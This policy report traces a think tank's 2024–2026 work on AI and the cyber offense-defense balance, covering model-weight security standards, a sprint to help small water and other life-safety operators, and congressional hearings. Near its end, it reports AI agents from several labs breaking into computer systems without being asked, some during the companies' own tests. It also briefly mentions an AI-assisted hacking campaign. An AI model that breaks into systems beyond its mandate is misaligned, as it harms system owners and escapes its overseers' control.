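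| National Academies (June 2026) | Attackers gain in the near term, and defenders may gain later | Attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders' work |
| GAO (November 2026) | Gains for both sides, with no overall winner in its summary | How well organizations manage the tools' risks, costs and integration |

IST expected AI to benefit defenders first and was unsure about later, while the National Academies expect it to benefit attackers first and perhaps defenders later. They differ largely in what they count as defensive work. IST concentrated on tasks that AI does well, such as reading alerts and searching code. The National Academies also considered the steps that must follow, such as confirming the alert, coordinating several teams, making the change and keeping the system running. An attacker with a faster search tool can use the result immediately. The backlog of unrepaired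 flaws fits the National Academies' account better.

The two verdicts are also 20 months apart, and both could have been right at the time. In September 2025, Withers still thought that AI had, on balance, helped defenders, so IST's near-term forecast probably held for about a year, at least for organizations with good security teams. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion because Withers, too, was giving a judgment rather than a measurement.

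Withers and Lohn disagree about which side computing power favors. Withers worried that the best AI would become too expensive for defenders to apply everywhere. If a thorough AI examination costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems must spend $5 million to check them all, whereas an attacker can choose 20 and spend $20,000. Lohn pointed out that an intruder already inside a network may have to make do with small models or limited data transfers to avoid setting off alarms, while the defender can run powerful agents on large servers. Both arguments seem right, but Withers's applies before a break-in and Lohn's applies after one.

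They agree that a defender needs AI that works nearly every time, because a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. An attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can try again after a failure. This difference weakens the home-field argument most for operational technology, where a mistaken change could stop a pump.

Lohn also questioned whether it makes sense to ask who wins. If AI made everything in cybersecurity cheaper, defenders might save the most because they spend the most, while attackers might use their savings to attack more often. The result might be more stolen data but fewer or shorter failures of critical systems, an outcome that a bank and a hospital would judge very differently.

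According to all five assessments, the outcome depends partly on defenders, but none of them measures it. The National Academies and GAO both say there is no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks. The National Academies hope defenders will gain a long-term advantage, which would grow with how much they can see of their own systems. This is the same home-field advantage that IST described, and operators with few records and no security staff would again lack it. The weakness of these operators became IST's main concern in autumn 2026.

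### IST's own work up to August 2026

Tang and colleagues described their study as the foundation of a broader project to identify where cybersecurity most needed collective effort. IST's list of a dozen reports from 2025 does not include a second assessment of the balance or an attempt to measure it. The follow-up work instead addressed separate topics. Besides the proposal on cloud services, all three authors contributed to a December 2025 paper with the World Economic Forum on phishing and online fraud. It called for safeguards in the basic layers of the internet and default protection for users. This goes further than the 2024 recommendation to educate the public, because it leaves less for the person reading the email to do.

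IST also ran a simulation in April 2025 that gave participants ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory that might be losing control of a model. In another simulation that July, AI company leaders and former senior officials had to make decisions with AI tools during a growing crisis. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, recalled that the exercise "was not going well". The industry participants expected the officials to use the tools decisively, but the officials replied that industry had the expertise and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. The 2024 study had assumed that defenders would benefit from adopting AI early, but people who have a tool may not be ready to rely on it in an emergency. A workshop in September considered how AI agents affect people's ability to make their own choices.

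The institute's largest AI security project of 2025 was about protecting the models themselves. RAND had proposed five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Security Level 5 (SL5) should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that no organization had reached SL5 or could reach it with existing tools and practices.

IST set up the SL5 Task Force to turn this idea into a standard. More than 100 people took part, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories, government specialists and data center providers. By the end of 2025 they had finished a first draft, version 0.1, with 43 controls in 10 families. The draft adds to the catalog of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST and covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains. It focuses on investments that take years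 and that companies would have to begin now to have a chance of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force also proposed clearance levels for laboratory staff.

This work matters to the offense-defense balance because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring or account bans. But SL5 would not have prevented the Claude campaign, because GTG-1002 used the model through Anthropic's service and didn't need to steal it. It also doesn't affect the cheap open models that the NCSC found attackers using. It is useful for keeping the strongest models from hostile actors, and perhaps for containing models that act on their own, which IST gives as a second purpose. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported the task force and funded Withers's report.

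IST's main new work in 2026 before the autumn was a survey of national security practitioners about AI. IST carried it out with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI and one of IST's 2025 donors (Verman and Karlen 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*). One concern was that the government cannot verify what AI laboratories say (Geller 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*). This concern applies to the evidence on cyberattacks, since both the account of the Claude campaign and the ledger of AI-found flaws come from Anthropic.

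## The autumn 2026 sprint and the advice to Congress

On September 3, 2026, IST began the Fragile Foundations Sprint, a 100-day effort to help small and rural operators of essential services withstand AI-assisted attacks. It is due to end on December 10. Joshua Corman, the institute's executive in residence for public safety and resilience, designed the sprint. Jen Ellis, an adjunct senior policy advisor, leads it with David Batz, who advises IST on protecting critical infrastructure.

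The sprint builds on UnDisruptable27, Corman's project on water and emergency healthcare. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), Jen Ellis wrote that the earlier work had emphasized the need for a broader response that covers other services whose failure endangers people.

IST had also reversed its 2024 study's general judgment about the offense-defense balance, though it was already worried about poorly defended organizations at the time of that study. In its *Fragile Foundations Launch Event Registration* (2026), an invitation to the sprint's closing event, IST warns of a "dangerous asymmetry" in which frontier AI is improving the ability to find and exploit software flaws considerably faster than the ability to defend against them. It considers the threat most urgent for operational technology.

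The warning comes from an event invitation that includes no measurements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published on December 3, ransomware and other destructive attacks have by some measures become less common in recent months, even as AI has exposed more flaws. The warning is therefore better supported as a claim about finding and repairing flaws than as a claim about damage already done.

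### Whom the sprint is for

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lists 55 "national critical functions" whose disruption would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. IST considered that too many to set priorities by. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) puts it, "When everything is critical, nothing is critical." The sprint therefore concentrates on life-safety critical functions, the services that directly keep people alive and safe. Its starting list has nine entries, some of which combine several of CISA's functions:

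- electricity
- water and wastewater
- medical care and access to medical records
- public safety
- emergency management
- food for people and animals
- rail transport
- pipelines
- wired communications and internet access

Including the last entry makes sense even though the project may tell some operators to disconnect from the internet. Hospitals and emergency call centers depend on these networks, so they have good reason to practice working without them. A short list can also leave out dependencies, such as chemical production, which supplies the chlorine that water plants need. IST says one of its working groups may revise the list.

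Within these services, the sprint is meant for "cyber-poor" operators, which lack the incentives, information or resources to defend themselves. In *Fragile Foundations*, an account of the kickoff call, Casey Ellis (2026), founder of the security company Bugcrowd, stresses that the term does not imply a lack of competence or goodwill. A rural water utility may have excellent engineers but nobody who works on computer security. Its pumps may run on 30-year-old programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) whose manufacturer no longer exists.

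Each kind of poverty needs a different remedy. A grant helps a utility that knows its controllers are exposed but can't afford to replace them. It helps much less if the utility has never heard of the problem or its board sees no reason to spend money on it.

These operators can still be attractive targets despite being poor, because an attacker who wants to disrupt a town doesn't need a victim who can pay. On November 25, 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard left an anti-Israel message on a screen at a water utility outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026). Nick Leiserson, president of IST's Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, which runs the sprint, warned in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations* (2026) that other intruders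 are positioning themselves inside such systems to use their access later.

### Five working groups

| Working group | Co-chairs | Main planned products |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences analysis | Mark Montgomery and Éireann Leverett | A ranking of the most harmful disruptions, a map of how functions depend on each other, and a prioritized risk map |
| OT sector engagement | Alison King and Mike Holcomb | An inventory of important suppliers, and wish lists for how frontier AI could help them |
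| Pragmatic guidance | Whitney Bowman-Zatzkin and Samara Moore | Jargon-free advice, questions for suppliers and insurers, and a list of free help |
| Novel mitigation analysis | Michael Daniel and Art Manion | A list of unconventional defenses with a score for each |
| Policy and incentives design | Matt Hayden and Megan Samford | An analysis of bad incentives, and briefings for legislators |

Montgomery is a retired rear admiral. A U.S. House hearing record lists him as senior director of a cyber center at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

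The consequences group will trace how one failure causes others. A power cut can stop a water plant's pumps, and a hospital without water may soon have to move its patients. The group will look for functions that have weak defenses and little money, and whose failure would have severe consequences. It will then assess how well government and industry have prepared in each sector.

The OT group studies the companies that supply and install industrial equipment. One of its ideas is a "Cash for Clunkers" program that would help operators replace unsupported equipment with equipment they can patch. Another is wider use of software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. If a common component turns out to have a flaw, a supplier with these lists can quickly tell which of its products contain that component.

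The novel mitigation group will consider unusual proposals, such as patching other people's devices without their consent. IST cites BrickerBot as a warning. This malicious software disabled poorly secured devices it could reach over the internet, and its creator apparently took no account of the many medical devices that run the same underlying software, BusyBox. The group plans to judge each proposal on questions such as whether it is legal, ethical, effective and fast enough, and who would have the authority to use it.

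IST thinks policymakers get most of their cyber advice from security vendors and large companies whose main concern is keeping data confidential. A water utility cares more about keeping the water running. The policy group is supposed to explain that difference to legislators and suggest how to change incentives that discourage resilience.

This is a lot to ask of volunteers. Casey Ellis reported that about 100 people joined the kickoff call and that the organizers asked for one to two hours a week. If all 100 did that for 14 weeks, they would contribute 1,400 to 2,800 hours, roughly one person's full-time work for a year. The planned 60-to-90-minute interviews with operators may be the most valuable part, because IST did not approach such operators for its 2024 study.

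### A day without the internet

IST says that cyber-poor operators "are unlikely to deploy AI-powered defenses". It therefore expects many of the best remedies to come from engineering, such as removing a connection or simplifying a system. If an operator can't protect something, the advice may be to disconnect it. According to Casey Ellis, Corman reasons that most fixes for cyber threats come from engineering, at least for now.

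Ordinary security methods can do damage here. For example, a network scan that is harmless in an office can permanently disable an old controller. Advice to patch faster doesn't help when the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

One proposal is a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff run a service by hand. The following example does not come from IST, and its numbers are invented.

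A town uses 400,000 gallons of water a day. One pump fills a tank at 30,000 gallons an hour, and the tank supplies the town by gravity. The tank holds 300,000 gallons, and the utility keeps 100,000 of those in reserve for fires. A controller starts and stops the pump according to the tank's water level, which a sensor reports over a cellular internet connection. The utility has one operator.

1. She chooses a mild weekday, warns the fire department and the state regulator, and fills the tank. She will reconnect everything if the level falls below 150,000 gallons.
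2. She unplugs the internet connections, including a modem that the equipment supplier uses for remote maintenance. The controller no longer receives the water level, so she switches the pump to manual and leaves it off.
3. The town draws about 16,700 gallons an hour. At that rate the tank would reach the fire reserve in 12 hours.
4. After six hours the tank has lost 100,000 gallons. She reads a gauge on its side, drives to the pump house and starts the pump. The tank now gains about 13,300 gallons an hour and is full again seven and a half hours later. If she doesn't return in time to stop the pump, the tank overflows.
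5. Between trips she tests the chlorine by hand and notes everything that went wrong.

A full cycle takes 13.5 hours and requires two trips, so she would make three or four trips a day, some of them at night. One person can do this for a day but not for a week, so the utility needs a second trained operator, perhaps a retired employee or someone from the next town. The drill might also uncover a rusted gauge, or emergency phone numbers that exist only online. A float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full would prevent an overflow without a computer. If the supplier's modem turns out not to be needed day to day, she can leave it unplugged until the next maintenance visit.

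All of this is cheap and requires neither AI nor a security team. But the drill assumes that the pump still works, and the town would have a harder problem if an intruder had already damaged it. A contractor's infected laptop can still reach a controller that has no internet connection. Disconnection also has a running cost, because remote monitoring often lets one person look after several sites.

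### Security basics and who gets AI last

Several officials and executives gave similar advice in 2026. Geller's *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, urged a focus on security basics. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership* (2026) reports that witnesses at a June hearing told Congress that state and local governments needed better basic cyber hygiene to get the most from AI defenses. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Margaret Cunningham, an executive at the security firm Darktrace, told Axios that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, while operators still have the problems they have had for years, such as exposed operational technology, difficulty patching, and systems they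 cannot simply switch off.

In the sprint, IST also puts old weaknesses first, but it defines the basics differently. Cyber hygiene usually means passwords, updates and backups. In its plan for the guidance group, IST starts with resilience goals and suggests that operators who meet them move on to CISA's introductory cybersecurity goals. I think that order is right for a utility whose equipment nobody can patch. It is less convincing for one with a weak password on an internet-facing controller, since changing the password takes a few minutes and could prevent an emergency.

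The sprint's approach also assumes that the benefits of AI will reach these operators last. That seems likely for tools that need staff to run them. Sam Rubin, an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Congress in December that too few organizations had adopted AI defenses. He wanted staff in security operations centers to use AI to find and contain attacks, but a town with one water operator has no such center.

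But an operator could benefit from AI without running it. A supplier could use a frontier model to find and fix flaws in its controllers, which is why the OT group is preparing wish lists. Outside firms could also monitor small networks for their operators. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project to protect water systems, plans to pay vendors to protect rural utilities, according to Geller's *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (2026). The project is seeking philanthropic grants, though its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that a coalition of private companies help secure the old industrial systems at water and electric utilities, partly by providing tools to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

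There is clearly demand for help. The Water Watch Center opened in August 2026 after Iran-linked attacks and heard from more than 100 water systems in about its first three months, Teale reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026). That is a tiny share of the country's tens of thousands of systems, and the utilities that ask for help already know they have a problem.

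### The November outages

In November 2026 a series of outages hit large organizations and services, including Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Officials said neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the patching itself appears to have caused the outages. AI had found many vulnerabilities, and organizations were hurrying to fix them.

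A patch can cause an outage because other programs may depend on the behavior it changes. Engineers normally test for this before installing a patch, but they have less time when hundreds of urgent patches arrive together. Old systems make the job harder. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expected businesses to keep struggling to upgrade aging computers as AI finds more serious flaws.

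The outages are therefore a side effect of defense, and perhaps an acceptable one. Companies fixed most of the problems quickly, and a delayed flight does less harm than a successful attack on an airline. Over time the repairs may leave software much safer, as IST predicted in 2024.

If Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase cannot patch quickly without interruptions, a small water utility with no test equipment will probably do worse, and its customers can't wait out an interruption as easily. Postponing the patch leaves the flaw open, while disconnecting the equipment at least gives the operator more time to decide.

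### The hearing on December 2

Leiserson took the institute's concerns to Congress on December 2, 2026, at a joint hearing of two House Oversight subcommittees, one on cybersecurity and the other on economic growth and energy policy (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). The immediate reason for the hearing was a series of break-ins over the previous six months by AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, some of which happened during the companies' own tests.

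In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity. He called for "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" ahead of a "coming storm". White reports two more specific requests in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

He first asked for better incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the 2022 law that also called for a joint ransomware task force, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. More than four years later, the government had still not put that requirement into effect. Until it does, Leiserson said, private companies' incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way", giving the government a very narrow view.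 If the same model of controller fails at ten small utilities in one week, each may think its fault is isolated, but an agency that receives all ten reports can warn other utilities.

In September, Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rules to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). By November 19 he was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, Geller reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026).

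Leiserson also asked the government to "stand in" for the many organizations that cannot respond to attacks alone. This request follows from the idea of the cyber-poor operator, and it goes further than IST's 2024 recommendations, which came without any funding. But CISA, the obvious agency to provide the help, has lost nearly a third of its staff since the start of the Trump administration. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people and reports that the acting director planned to hire 300. Without more staff, CISA could end up with good records of attacks but few people to help organizations respond to them.

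Two other witnesses focused on the companies that make AI. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress for new mandatory rules, Johnson reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Developers would have to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards.

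Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, preferred to "put our existing laws to work". Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed to the commission's power to investigate companies' data security practices. He argued that the recent break-ins trace to the people who designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can require those people to take reasonable care. If existing law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe, he would accept a new, clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks.

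When Representative Eric Burlison asked what was wrong with current law, he cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking statute. The act may fall short because it requires a specific intent to enter a computer without permission, and Johnson notes that in many of the recent cases nobody had asked the AI agent to break in. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a person intended the break-in, although the FTC's civil powers might still apply.

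Leiserson's proposals are compatible with either approach because Plummer and Chilson disagree about how to make developers more careful, while Leiserson was asking what happens to the organizations that get attacked anyway. Even perfect control of American laboratories would not protect a water utility from a criminal with a cheap open model. Leiserson and Plummer both want more reporting, Leiserson from infrastructure operators under CIRCIA and Plummer from AI developers. An investigator would often need both reports to establish what happened at the victim's end and what the model did.

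Congress may not act on any of this soon. Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January, while Burlison warned that a regulation can take two or three years to write and that the technology will have changed by then. His objection applies more to rules about AI models than to help for utilities, because utilities' controllers may be decades old.

As of December 5, 2026, IST has not released the sprint's findings. It plans to present them at the Capitol on December 9, with Corman, Leiserson, several co-chairs and an operator of a life-safety service. Until then, nobody outside the project can judge whether the planned risk map, guidance and scored list of defenses would help a utility. On December 10, a House Homeland Security subcommittee will hold a hearing on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When*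 lists witnesses including Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, and Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition.
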